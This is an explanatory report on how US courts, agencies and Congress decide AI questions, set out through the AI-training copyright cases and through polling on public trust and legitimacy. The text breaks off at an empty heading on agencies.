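# Courts, agencies and legislatures as places to settle questions about AI: public legitimacy, durability and technical competence

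## How courts, agencies and legislatures make decisions

In the United States, courts, administrative agencies and legislatures all make binding decisions about new technology. Courts decide lawsuits, agencies issue rules under powers that a legislature has given them, and legislatures pass statutes. All three now handle disputes about artificial intelligence (AI), including copyright in training data and the safety of chatbots for children, and the same dispute can often go to more than one of them. The institution that decides a question is its venue.

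Three criteria matter most when comparing venues for AI questions. Perceived legitimacy is the public's belief that an institution has the right to decide, whatever it decides. Durability is how long a decision stays in force and officials enforce it. Technical competence is the ability to find the relevant facts, turn them into a workable rule and revise the rule when the facts change. In 2016, the lawyer Matthew Scherer compared the venues' technical competence with AI in mind.

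Suppose a company buys software that scores job applications, and its recruiters call only the applicants with high scores. Suppose also that no existing law explicitly says whether the company must tell applicants that an AI system scored them. A court, an agency and a legislature would each use a different procedure to decide this.

### In court

A court can take up the question only if somebody sues, and in federal court that person needs standing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *An Introduction to Judicial Review of Federal Agency Action* (2025), the plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury that is fairly traceable to the defendant and that a favourable ruling is likely to redress. An interest in good government that every citizen shares does not qualify, so a professor who thinks secret scoring is wrong cannot sue over it. A rejected applicant might be able to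 if she can show that the silence harmed her, for instance because the software had mixed up her record with a stranger's and she never had the chance to correct it.

She also needs a law to sue under. Suppose a statute requires employers to tell applicants when they rely on a background report from an outside firm. Her lawyers argue that the AI score is such a report, and the company's lawyers argue that it is not. Their dispute about AI is then over the meaning of a phrase that Congress wrote before such software existed.

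The next steps are much the same in every federal civil case, according to U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*. The applicant files a complaint, which states her injury, how the company caused it and what she wants from the court: money, an order to stop the conduct, or a declaration of her rights. During discovery, each side must then give information to the other, and lawyers question witnesses under oath. The applicant's lawyers might learn for the first time at this stage which features of an application lower the score.

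Ordinary witnesses may testify only about what they know firsthand. Each side usually finds and pays its own expert witnesses, who may offer opinions if the judge decides their methods are sound enough for the jury to hear. In this case, a computer scientist for the applicant and another for the software vendor would probably disagree about what the score measures. A jury, or the judge if neither side wants a jury, then decides whether the applicant's account is more likely true than not.

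Few cases reach trial. Judges encourage the parties to settle, and a settlement agreement is a contract that ends the lawsuit, usually without a ruling on the law. Judges end other cases before trial by ruling on a motion, according to U.S. Courts. Only 1,462 of the 355,243 civil cases counted in U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Courts–Median Time Intervals From Filing to Disposition of Civil Cases* for the year to September 2025 ended during a trial. One Florida district accounts for 148,428 of those cases, but even without it the share is about seven in a thousand.

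How long a lawsuit takes depends on which of these endings it reaches. According to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*, the median federal civil case in the year to June 2026 lasted 6.9 months from filing to its end. The median wait for a trial was 33.7 months, and in Washington, D.C., it was 66.4 months.

If the applicant wins, the judgment binds only her and the company. If the company appeals, a higher court will review the record for legal errors without rehearing the witnesses. Its ruling has a wider effect through precedent, the principle that a court must follow earlier rulings on the same point of law by the courts above it. A federal appeals court's ruling binds the trial courts in its region, and a Supreme Court ruling on federal law binds every court in the country. A federal trial judge's ruling binds no other judge, and a settlement creates no precedent.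 For some years, then, employers in California might have to disclose AI scores while employers in Texas do not.

Judges normally explain their rulings on the law in written opinions, though a jury gives a verdict without reasons. The two sides control the case. Outsiders such as trade associations or civil rights groups can ask to file a brief as a "friend of the court", but they cannot call witnesses and have no say in whether the two sides settle.

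### In an agency

Rulemaking is how an agency issues binding general rules, and it requires a statute that gives the agency the power to do so. For example, if Congress once authorised a labour agency to make rules about hiring records, and the agency's lawyers think that a score is a hiring record, the agency might use that power to make rules about scores.

An agency can start writing a rule without waiting for an injured person to bring a case. Congress sometimes orders an agency to write a rule, but more often, according to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), agency staff choose their own priorities. Accidents, new technologies, lawsuits, presidential directives and petitions from the public can influence that choice. The professor who could not sue can petition the agency like anyone else, although the agency need not act on the petition.

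The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice identifies the agency's legal authority, explains the problem and normally contains the text of the proposed rule. For example, the rule might require employers to tell each applicant in writing, before any decision, that software scored the application. Anyone may comment, usually within 30 to 60 days, or 180 days or more for some complex proposals. The software vendor can object that the definition of "score" covers simple keyword searches. A union can ask that applicants receive the score itself.

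The agency must base its decision on the rulemaking record, which consists of the public comments and the studies, expert opinions and facts it has gathered. It may not decide by how many people wrote in on each side, so ten thousand copies of one letter count for less than a single submission with good data on what disclosure does to applicants. When it publishes the final rule, the agency must give its reasons, respond to the major criticisms and explain why it rejected the alternatives. Agencies have a heavier duty to give the public reasons than courts or legislatures do.

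The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs also reviews a significant rule before the agency proposes it and again before the agency publishes the final version. The office checks the agency's analysis of costs and benefits and, according to the Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026), whether the rule fits the President's policy preferences. Once in force, the rule binds everyone it covers, in this case every employer in the country that scores applicants with software. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that a valid rule of this kind binds people "to the same extent as a congressional statute".

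Agencies can issue guidance without notice and comment, but guidance may only explain existing law, not add new duties. They may also skip the procedure in emergencies or in military and foreign affairs. The executive branch has used such routes to act on AI. *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) criticizes the Trump administration for using export-control powers as a "kill switch" in a dispute over the AI models Mythos and Fable, and calls on Congress to hold those powers to the same standards as the rest of AI regulation.

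Estimates of how long a rule takes vary widely, partly because researchers start counting at different points. The Regulatory Review's *Is the Rulemaking Process Really a Quagmire?* (2013) reports on research that counted from the announced draft to the final rule and found a median of 12 months and a mean of 18, with about a tenth of rules taking more than three years. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports figures from the advocacy group Public Citizen, which looked only at economically significant rules and counted from when an agency first listed the rule on its agenda. These rules took about two and a half years on average, and almost four at the Environmental Protection Agency. The average exceeded four years when the agency had first published an advance notice asking for information, either because the extra step takes time or because agencies use it for the hard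 cases.

Workplace safety standards take even longer. Safety+Health's *Road to rulemaking* reports a 2012 finding by Congress's auditors that standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average, and some took 19. A rule about AI scores in hiring would be new and contested, so the longer figures are probably the better guide to how long it would take.

An employer that objects to the final rule can sue without waiting to be fined, because courts will usually review a rule at once if it forces a company to change its conduct or risk serious penalties. The court may set the rule aside if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded the power Congress gave it, violated the Constitution or skipped a required step. The court then usually sends the rule back to the agency, which may have to reopen the comment period or start again. The default deadline for suing is six years.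 Since the Supreme Court's *Corner Post* decision, that period starts when the plaintiff is injured, so a company founded long after the rule was issued can still challenge it.

### In Congress

Only a member of the House or Senate can introduce a bill, so anyone else, including the President, has to persuade a member to do it. The bill then goes to a committee, whose chair largely decides whether the committee acts on it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025) explains. The committee may hold a hearing, where witnesses it chooses speak briefly and answer questions, but a bill can move forward without one. The committee may also hold a markup, where members vote on amendments.

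A bill needs a majority to pass the House, or two thirds under the fast procedure that the House uses for most bills. The Senate is harder because it usually takes 60 of the 100 senators to end debate and force a final vote. Both chambers must agree on identical text. The President then has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill. Congress can override a veto only with two thirds of each chamber, which rarely happens.

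Bills in Congress have no typical duration, but a bill dies if it has not become law when the two-year Congress ends, and someone must introduce it again. LegiScan's *US Congress Legislature*, a running count of bills and resolutions, lists 19,315 introduced in the 2023–2024 Congress and 275 completed, or about 1.4 percent.

A statute on AI scores could bind every employer in the country from a date that Congress chose, and it could answer the question directly, without an older law to interpret. Congress does not have to give reasons for a statute. Committees often publish a report on a bill, but the statute is equally valid whether members voted for it because of the evidence or because of a bargain over something else.

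Congress does not enforce its own statutes, so a statute has to assign enforcement to an agency, the Justice Department or the states, or give applicants a right to sue. If the drafters left the term "AI system" vague, an agency official or a judge would later have to decide whether a formula in a spreadsheet counts as one.

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no general law on AI. Beier and MacCarthy called for one in July, when the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House proposal, was a discussion draft that its sponsors were circulating for reactions. In September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that consensus was elusive and that President Trump remained opposed to regulation. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to delay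 the recess until members had passed AI safeguards.

State legislatures have moved faster. Illinois, for example, now requires yearly outside audits of large AI models. Democrats are set to control both chambers of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith and colleagues (2026) expect the patchwork of state laws to survive that change and consider a federal standard only a possibility.

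### How the venues are linked

A question seldom stays in one venue. American courts can strike down agency rules, and they can also strike down statutes that violate the Constitution. An employer might argue, for example, that a law forcing it to describe its hiring software to applicants violates its freedom of speech. If Congress dislikes how a court interprets a statute, it can amend the statute, but overriding a ruling on the Constitution requires a constitutional amendment. Courts can also order an agency to act when it has delayed unreasonably. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended the practice of deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, so judges now decide for themselves how far an agency's power reaches.

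Congress can limit agencies by taking back power it granted them, refusing to fund a rule's enforcement, or canceling a new rule through a resolution that the President signs. The agency may not reissue a rule canceled this way in the same form without new approval from Congress. Congress can also override state law with federal law, which lawyers call preemption. The disclosure question could begin as a lawsuit, move to Congress when employers complain about the ruling, go to an agency that must fill in the details, and then return to court.

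In the European Union, generally only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can propose legislation, and both the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers must agree to it. A regulation such as the AI Act applies directly in every member state, and national authorities and the Commission share enforcement. The EU's Court of Justice can annul EU legislation and interprets it when national courts ask.

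## What it means for a question to be settled

People who call a legal question settled may mean any of three things. A decision is legally final when the losing side has no appeal or other challenge left. A practice is stable when the people and companies involved know what they can do and keep doing it. The public accepts an outcome when most people, including many who wanted a different one, have stopped trying to change it. A fully settled question is settled in all three senses, but each can hold without the other two.

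In 1962 and 1963 the Supreme Court ruled that public schools may not lead pupils in prayer or Bible reading. The rulings were final because nobody could appeal them, but many schools continued the practices for years and most Americans told pollsters they disapproved of the rulings. A practice can also be stable without a final legal decision or public approval. For years data brokers routinely sold the location of Americans' phones, although no federal statute or Supreme Court ruling clearly allowed it and surveys found most people worried about how companies used their data.

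The public accepted the national Do Not Call list before its legal status was settled. By September 2003, people had registered about 50 million phone numbers to block telemarketing calls. That month, just before the list was to take effect, two federal judges ruled against it. One found that the Federal Trade Commission lacked the authority to run it, and the other found that it violated free speech. Congress gave the commission that authority within days, and an appeals court upheld the list the next year.

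The three senses have also diverged in the dispute over whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted work without permission. People have sued over the question since 2020, and an agency has published a long report on it. Congress could answer it by amending the Copyright Act but has not.

### Fair use and market harm

Copyright gives the owner of a book, article or song the exclusive right to copy it, with some exceptions. Training an AI program involves copying, because a developer has to duplicate text before the program can learn from it. AI companies usually argue that this copying is fair use, the exception that lets a reviewer quote from a novel. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that recording a television show at home to watch later was fair use.

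According to the law firm Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025), a judge must weigh four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied, and the effect on the work's value and potential market. Under the first factor, judges ask whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. The fourth factor, market harm, doesn't include every loss. A harsh review may ruin a novel's sales, but copyright law ignores that loss because the review doesn't replace the novel.

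Suppose a company trains a chatbot on a novelist's thrillers without paying her. If the chatbot prints out whole chapters on request, some readers will not buy the book. Both sides agree that this harm counts, but they disagree about two others.

The first is the license fee that the company never paid. Developers say counting this fee is circular. An owner can always claim that someone who copied for free should have paid, but she has a right to a fee only if the use was unfair. Copyright owners reply that some AI companies now pay for training data, so owners are losing real sales.

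The second is market dilution. Even if the chatbot never repeats one of her sentences, people can use it to produce thousands of passable thrillers, and her books sell less as a result. Developers object that copyright has never protected writers from competition by new books, including books by people who learned to write by reading hers. Copyright owners answer that no human reader could learn from her and then produce competing books on that scale.

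### The trial rulings of 2025

Three federal trial judges ruled on AI training in 2025. The first case was about a search engine rather than a chatbot. The startup Ross Intelligence built it to answer lawyers' plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal database, helps lawyers find such passages with headnotes, its editors' short summaries of points of law. Thomson Reuters refused Ross a license, and Ross got around the refusal by hiring a contractor, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. The contractor's staff wrote about 25,000 training memos, often taking their questions from the headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued in May 2020.

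Judge Stephanos Bibas decided in 2023 that a jury should weigh fair use. He postponed the trial two days before it was due to start, and in February 2025 he reversed himself and ruled for Thomson Reuters on 2,243 headnotes. According to the extracts in Barry Sookman's *AI training copyright infringement and fair use Thomson Reuters v Ross* (2025), he identified two markets that mattered: legal-research platforms, where Ross meant to compete, and "data to train legal AIs". The second was only a potential market, but he thought harm to a potential market was enough.

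The other two rulings came in June 2025 from two judges in San Francisco, and both concerned generative AI, which produces new text. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Judge William Alsup split his ruling, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reported. He held that training Claude on the books was fair use. He thought the use was highly transformative, and the authors had not claimed that Claude gave its users copies of their books. He also approved of Anthropic's buying printed books and scanning them. But the company had downloaded more than seven million books from pirate sites to keep in a permanent library, and he held that this was not fair use. He dismissed the dilution argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books.

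Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against thirteen authors. He also considered the training highly transformative. The authors argued that Meta's Llama models could reproduce their text, but tests had extracted no more than about 50 words from any of their books. Chhabria rejected their claim of lost license fees as circular. He thought dilution was their best argument and would often defeat a fair-use defense, but the authors had barely raised it and had no evidence for it. He wrote that training on copyrighted work without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, but these authors had failed to prove their case.

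Both San Francisco judges ruled for the developer on training, although PYMNTS's *Courts Split on Whether AI Training Is Fair Use* (2026) describes their rulings as opposites. They disagreed about market harm, which matters more for later cases than for these two. An author with good evidence of falling sales would probably lose before Alsup and might well win before Chhabria. Alsup also judged the pirate library as a separate use, while Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were for. Bibas counted the potential market for licensing training data, and the other two judges did not. Some of these differences come from the facts, since Ross, the developer in Bibas's case, was building a rival to the product it copied. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* makes the same point about the two San Francisco cases, where each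 judge ruled on the evidence in front of him.

### What the Bartz settlement ended

Alsup's ruling left Anthropic facing a trial over the pirate library. He had also let the case go ahead as a class action on behalf of other copyright owners whose books were pirated. Copyright law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work. The list of eligible books eventually reached about 480,000, so the maximum was about $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and to destroy the pirated files. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that a judge approved the settlement in July 2026.

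The agreement ended the class members' claims over what Anthropic had already done with the listed books. It gave the company no license for future training and did not cover claims that Claude's answers copy a book. Owners who opted out or whose books were not on the list kept their claims. Other AI companies gained no protection, and Anthropic still faces new lawsuits. According to Mills, Canadian news publishers sued it in October 2026, partly for getting around technical barriers that protect their work.

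Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to avoid a trial over piracy, after Alsup had already ruled that the training was lawful. The sum is a better guide to what a pirate library can cost, and Mills reads too much into it by calling it a benchmark for developers who train on unlicensed material.

The settlement also prevented an appeal that could have set a precedent in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, where many leading AI companies have their headquarters. Settlements in other AI disputes, such as the suits over harm from chatbots, have the same effect.

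### The first ruling from an appeals court

Ross appealed, and on September 29, 2026, the Third Circuit, which covers Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, upheld the ruling for Thomson Reuters. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), it was the first American appeals court to decide a case on AI training. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case" (*Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, 2026).

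Ross had argued that its users never saw a headnote, only passages from public court opinions. The judges granted that training was arguably a slightly different use, but Ross used the headnotes to build a product that would help lawyers find the law, which is also what Westlaw uses them for. They considered this "minimally transformative, at best". Ross could have written its training questions from about ten million opinions that nobody owns, but it used the headnotes because that was easier. Brinsa reports that the court ruled against Ross on market harm because it was building a substitute in Westlaw's own market. Ross also argued that its copying would widen access to the law and that losing would hold back AI development, but these arguments did not change the outcome.

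The ruling's reach is open to dispute. Montgomery-Reeves noted that Ross's system was not generative, and Thomson Reuters had told the court that its case differed from other disputes over AI training (Hughes, 2025, *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*). Mills reads the ruling much more broadly, to mean that training is not fair use wherever a licensing market for the data exists or is emerging. But the opinion's summary of its reasons mentions a direct competitor and a highly similar purpose, and does not mention licensing. A judge in a chatbot case could follow the Third Circuit's method and still reach a different result, because a chatbot that writes poems and debugs code has a less obvious rival than Ross did.

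The ruling is not yet final either. On December 2, 2026, the court refused to rehear the case, and Ross's lawyers say the company will ask the Supreme Court to take it (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*). The appeal dealt with only two questions that Bibas had sent up early, so even a final answer to those would not end the lawsuit. For Ross, the practical question was settled in 2021, when it closed its platform, blaming the cost of the litigation.

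### *New York Times v. OpenAI*

The biggest pending test is the lawsuit The New York Times filed in December 2023 against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and its partner Microsoft. A federal court in Manhattan is handling the case together with similar suits by other publishers and authors. Both companies have asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that the important facts are not in dispute. The judge had not ruled by early November 2026, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

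The news publishers claim 10.8 million works and want damages for each article. The legal minimum is normally $750 per work, so the minimum award would be about $8 billion if every work qualified.

The developers mainly argue that a model analyzes text and does not republish it. The Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group, wrote in its brief that training is among the "most clearly transformative uses" that courts have had to judge. Several other briefs attack the dilution theory. The publishers reply, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), that ChatGPT serves the same purpose as a newspaper when it tells people the news. They add that the companies copied whole articles, although the companies' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalize. They also say the developers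 have the burden of showing there was no market harm.

The publishers have stronger evidence of market harm than the plaintiffs had in *Kadrey*. *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026) describes internal documents that the court unsealed in September 2026. Nick Turley, OpenAI's head of ChatGPT, had written that the company's products "are largely substitutive, period". Microsoft had recorded 83 to 93 percent fewer clicks through to the Times and Daily News sites from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary Bing search engine.

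This evidence may be less relevant to training than to what chatbots do afterwards. When someone asks about today's news, a chatbot can fetch an article from the web and answer from its text, which would take readers from the Times even if the model had never trained on a newspaper. In a proposed brief supporting neither side, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, argued that training was probably fair use but that reproducing fetched pages in answers probably was not. The publishers reject this distinction and say that both kinds of copying serve to deliver news.

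The US government has told the judge that training on copyrighted texts should not expose the developers to broad liability, according to Law360's *DOJ Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Fair Use Defense In NYT IP Case*. Its opinion may carry some weight, but the government is not a party and the judge does not have to agree.

### The Copyright Office's report

Another part of the government, the Copyright Office, had already given a less favorable answer. The Office, which is part of the Library of Congress, registers copyrights and advises Congress. In 2023 it asked for public comments on AI and received more than 10,000. In May 2025 it released a report on training, concluding that some training would qualify as fair use and some would not. It put noncommercial research that does not reproduce the works in its output at the fair use end, and commercial use of vast numbers of works to generate competing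 material at the other, especially when the developer got the works illegally. The Office took the dilution argument seriously, as Chhabria did a few weeks later, and recommended that the government let licensing markets develop before stepping in.

The Copyright Office's procedure resembled a rulemaking, but its report is only advisory. Congress has left fair use to the courts and has not given the Office the power to make binding rules about it, so judges can adopt the report's reasoning or ignore it. The Office also released the report as a "pre-publication version". The next day President Trump fired the Office's head, Shira Perlmutter, who then sued to keep her job. Whether the report was the reason is disputed, but the firing made the Office look less like a final authority.

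### What is settled so far

Legally, very little is final. The settlement has closed the class's claims against Anthropic over past use of the listed books. Trial judges in the Third Circuit must now follow the Ross ruling, at least until the Supreme Court acts on it, so the law there is fairly clear for a company that copies a rival's editorial work to build a substitute. For generative AI, there are only trial rulings, a pending decision in New York and an advisory report. Even if the New York judge rules outright for one side, the other will almost certainly appeal.

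Practice is mostly more stable than the law. Developers kept training on copyrighted work while the lawsuits were pending, and no ruling so far has made a leading AI company stop. Alsup's ruling and the settlement give companies a strong reason to buy books rather than pirate them. Licensing has grown alongside unlicensed training. OpenAI has signed deals with several news publishers, and the Times itself licensed its articles to Amazon in 2025. Publishers who object block the companies' web crawlers and sue. These practices could change quickly, because copyright law lets a judge order the destruction of infringing copies, and a developer that lost might have to pay damages on millions of works.

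Acceptance is the hardest of the three to judge, because the people who have reacted publicly so far mostly have a stake in the result. Madigan (2026) welcomed the implications of the Ross ruling on behalf of the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*. Authors Alliance called the same ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). Its main complaint was about merger, the doctrine that copyright does not protect wording when there are only a few ways to express an idea. Ross's own lawyers argued that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", according to Law360's *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*.

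Creators are divided. Authors Alliance is a group for authors, and a composer, a comedian and the writer Kevin Kelly were among those who filed briefs for fair use in the OpenAI case, while other writers are suing OpenAI. None of this is good evidence of what the wider public thinks, and most people have probably never heard of the Third Circuit. Still, the parties seem to think public opinion matters. A week after the publishers filed their arguments, and before the judge had ruled, OpenAI published excerpts from twenty briefs supporting it on its website and accused the Times of seeking "an undeserved payday".

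## Perceived legitimacy and how it is measured

Perceived legitimacy is the belief that an institution had the right to make a decision. Many political scientists think that when a court, an agency or a legislature decides a contested question, the people who lose are more willing to accept the outcome if they hold this belief. Researchers measure it with surveys. Most published polls instead measure something related, such as whether people like what an institution has been doing lately. A poll that finds low approval of Congress therefore does not show that people would reject a federal law on AI.

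### The right to decide

Suppose a federal appeals court rules that the company that uses software to score job applicants does not have to tell them. A rejected applicant may think the ruling is wrong, disapprove of how judges have been doing their jobs, and have little confidence that courts treat people like her fairly. The court still has perceived legitimacy for her if she thinks that judges should decide what a federal statute means and that everyone should follow the ruling until Congress changes the law. A recruiter at the company might be happy with the ruling but think that unelected judges had no right to make it.

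A pollster would need separate questions to measure agreement, job approval, confidence and perceived legitimacy. Agreement is about a single decision, and job approval is about recent performance. Confidence is vaguer, because people may be thinking of an institution's honesty, competence or politics when they answer. Perceived legitimacy is about an institution's right to decide, even when the person dislikes the decision. The four attitudes are hard to tell apart in survey data because they often change together, since people who hate a court's rulings tend to start doubting its authority.

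Normative legitimacy, unlike perceived legitimacy, is whether an institution in fact has the right to decide, by some standard of justice or democracy. Such standards include whether the people affected could vote for those who decided, whether the procedure was fair and whether the result respects basic rights. Opinion polls can't show whether an institution meets these standards. In the early twentieth century most Black citizens in the American South could not vote, yet many white residents regarded their state legislatures as fully entitled to govern. Conversely, an agency may act under a clear statute, answer every serious comment and publish its reasons, and still have little perceived legitimacy because most people have never heard of it.

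### Diffuse and specific support

Most of this research uses a distinction that the political scientist David Easton drew in a 1965 book on political systems, between specific support, which is approval of what an institution has recently done, and diffuse support, which is a lasting attachment that does not depend on its latest decisions. Easton described diffuse support as a "reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will" that helps people tolerate decisions they oppose. A court with strong diffuse support can rule against the majority and still expect people to comply, although a long run of unpopular rulings might weaken that support.

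People can give specific support only to institutions whose work they notice. Few Americans could name anything the Third Circuit has done, so its ruling against Ross Intelligence on AI training cannot have changed its specific support much. People who accept that ruling when they hear of it will probably do so because of their general attitude to courts.

James Gibson and Gregory Caldeira, also political scientists, developed survey questions to measure diffuse support for the Supreme Court. They ask people whether they agree with a series of statements. One is that if the Court started making many decisions that most people disagreed with, it might be better to do away with it altogether. Others are that justices who consistently rule against what the majority wants should be removed, that the Court should be made less independent, and that its right to decide certain controversial issues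 should be reduced. The more statements a person rejects, the higher their score for diffuse support.

The statements work because they direct attention away from the latest rulings. A Democrat who dislikes every major decision of the past five years can still oppose abolishing the Court, as most Americans did in surveys from the early 2000s. But abolition is so extreme that even a person with little loyalty to the Court may oppose it. Another statement, that the Court gets too mixed up in politics, sounds more like a complaint about its performance. Brandon Bartels and Christopher Johnston argued in 2013 that the answers depend heavily on whether people think the Court's rulings match their own politics. If they are right, diffuse support is less independent of specific support than Easton's theory implies.

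Regular polls seldom include these statements. The closest figures for 2026 come from Marquette Law School, which asked about proposals to change the Court. In September, 89 percent of adults favored enforcing a strict ethics code for the justices, 79 percent favored limiting their terms and 53 percent favored adding justices (Conway, 2026, *Marquette Law School Poll finds approval of United States Supreme Court declines*).

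Not all of this reflects hostility to the Court. In the same poll, 43 percent approved of how the Court was doing its job, so at least about three quarters of them must also have wanted the ethics code, and at least half must have wanted term limits. Someone can support term limits out of respect for the Court and a wish to make it less partisan. Support for adding justices comes closer to what Gibson and Caldeira had in mind, because many supporters hope it will change how the Court rules. But Marquette did not ask people to imagine a run of unpopular decisions, so its figures are a weak substitute for a measure of diffuse support.

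### Courts and Congress in 2026

From June 1 to 15, 2026, Gallup phoned 1,001 adults and asked whether they had a great deal, quite a lot, some or very little confidence in each of 17 institutions. Gallup counts the first two answers as confidence. *June Wave 1* (2026) reports that 27 percent had confidence in the Supreme Court, 17 percent in the criminal justice system and 9 percent in Congress. Congress ranked last, and 52 percent had very little confidence in it. Confidence in the Court was 50 percent in 2001 and 40 percent in 2020.

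Confidence in the Court now depends heavily on party. In June, 52 percent of Republicans had confidence in it, compared with 12 percent of Democrats. A ruling on whether AI companies may train on copyrighted books would come from an institution in which 87 percent of Republicans have at least some confidence and 58 percent of Democrats have very little or none. Congress divides the parties less because few people in either have confidence in it, just 14 percent of Republicans and 4 percent of Democrats. Gallup's *Confidence in U.S. Institutions Remains Near All-Time Low* attributes part of the general decline to the loss of shared faith in institutions, with confidence now varying according to who holds power.

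Gallup's figure for the criminal justice system is a poor guide to how people see the courts that handle AI disputes. That phrase probably makes people think of police, prosecutors and prisons as well as judges, and most AI disputes go to civil courts, which Gallup's list doesn't include. People may also rate courts better for a particular job than in general. States United's *Americans Trust State and Local Officials the Most in Running Elections* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,537 adults in May, in which people across the political spectrum trusted courts to judge claims of election fraud fairly. States United is an advocacy group, but the finding is plausible because courts routinely judge evidence of fraud.

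Job approval is the usual measure of specific support. From July 1 to 19, Gallup (2026) asked 1,200 adults by phone whether they approved of how the Court was handling its job. Thirty-three percent approved, the lowest share since Gallup began asking in 2000, and 61 percent disapproved. *Americans have never trusted the Supreme Court less* (Lotz, 2026) reports 34 percent approval in September.

The fall was mostly among Republicans, whose approval dropped from 79 percent in September 2025 to 58 percent in July 2026, according to the ABA Journal's *Supreme Court public approval rating hits all-time low* (2026). Between those dates, the Court struck down President Trump's global tariffs and his attempt to limit birthright citizenship. Specific support is expected to fall in this way when people dislike an institution's decisions.

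The rulings did not win over Democrats, though many must have welcomed both. Only 12 percent of Democrats approved of the Court in July, perhaps partly because they still saw it as the president's ally. In Marquette's September poll, 75 percent of Democrats thought the Court had ruled for the Trump administration often or fairly often, compared with 46 percent of Republicans. People may give an institution they see as partisan little credit for a single ruling they like.

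### Why the pollsters differ

Marquette's approval figures are higher than Gallup's. Its poll of 1,023 adults from September 2 to 9 found that 43 percent approved of the Court, 9 points more than Gallup found that month. Both pollsters ask, in almost the same words, about the way the Court "is handling its job". The gap is too large to be chance, since the margin of error is about 3 points for Marquette's poll and about 4 for a typical Gallup poll of this kind.

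The gap is also fairly constant. Marquette's figure was 10 points higher than Gallup's in July 2025, 8 points higher that September and 14 points higher in July 2026. A difference in method is a more likely explanation than news about the Court between polls, which would sometimes make Marquette's figure the lower one.

The most likely cause of the gap between the two polls is that they offer different answers. Gallup asks people whether they approve or disapprove, while Marquette Law School (2026) lets them approve or disapprove strongly or somewhat. People with mixed feelings may find it easier to pick "somewhat approve" than to say they approve without qualification. Gallup also records people with no opinion, who made up 5 percent of its July sample, while everyone in Marquette's published figures either approves or disapproves. This second difference explains only a small part of the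 gap, because splitting Gallup's people with no opinion evenly would raise its July approval figure to about 36 percent.

The two pollsters also reach people differently. Gallup's interviewers call random phone numbers, while Marquette's respondents answer mostly online, and people who agree to take online surveys may differ from people who answer a stranger's call. People also often give more favorable answers to a live interviewer than on a screen, which would raise Gallup's figure. Measuring how much each difference contributes would require an experiment that changes one at a time.

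Measured support for the Court varies with the survey question. Pew Research Center's *Favorable views of the Supreme Court remain near historic low* (2026) reports that 45 percent of adults had a favorable opinion of the Court in a survey from July 6 to 12. Gallup's question about trust in each branch of government produces much higher figures than its question about confidence. In September 2026, 54 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the judicial branch, so at most 46 percent trusted it, compared with the 27 percent who had confidence in the Court in June.

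Most of that difference probably comes from the middle of the scale. The trust question offers four answers: a great deal, a fair amount, not very much and none at all (Gallup, 2024). Someone with moderate faith in judges will choose "a fair amount", which Gallup counts as trust. The same person is likely to answer the confidence question with "some", which Gallup does not count as confidence. In June, 32 percent chose "some" for the Supreme Court. The trust question also asks about the whole judicial branch, although it describes the branch as headed by the Court.

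So comparing one institution's approval with another's confidence rating makes little sense. The trust question is more useful here because Gallup asks it about all three branches. In 2025, 49 percent trusted the judicial branch, 41 percent the executive branch and 32 percent the legislative branch, according to Semafor's *Americans’ trust in govt nears five-decade low, poll finds* (2025). The judicial branch led Congress by 17 points on trust, about the same as the Supreme Court's 18-point lead over Congress on confidence in June 2026.

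The low ratings are good evidence that people dislike how Congress works. They are very weak evidence about its perceived legitimacy, and they don't show that people think Congress has less right than the courts to make decisions, because neither question asked who else should decide. Many Americans who despise Congress would still say that only Congress can pass a federal law, and few of them would want the Supreme Court to write one.

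### Agencies

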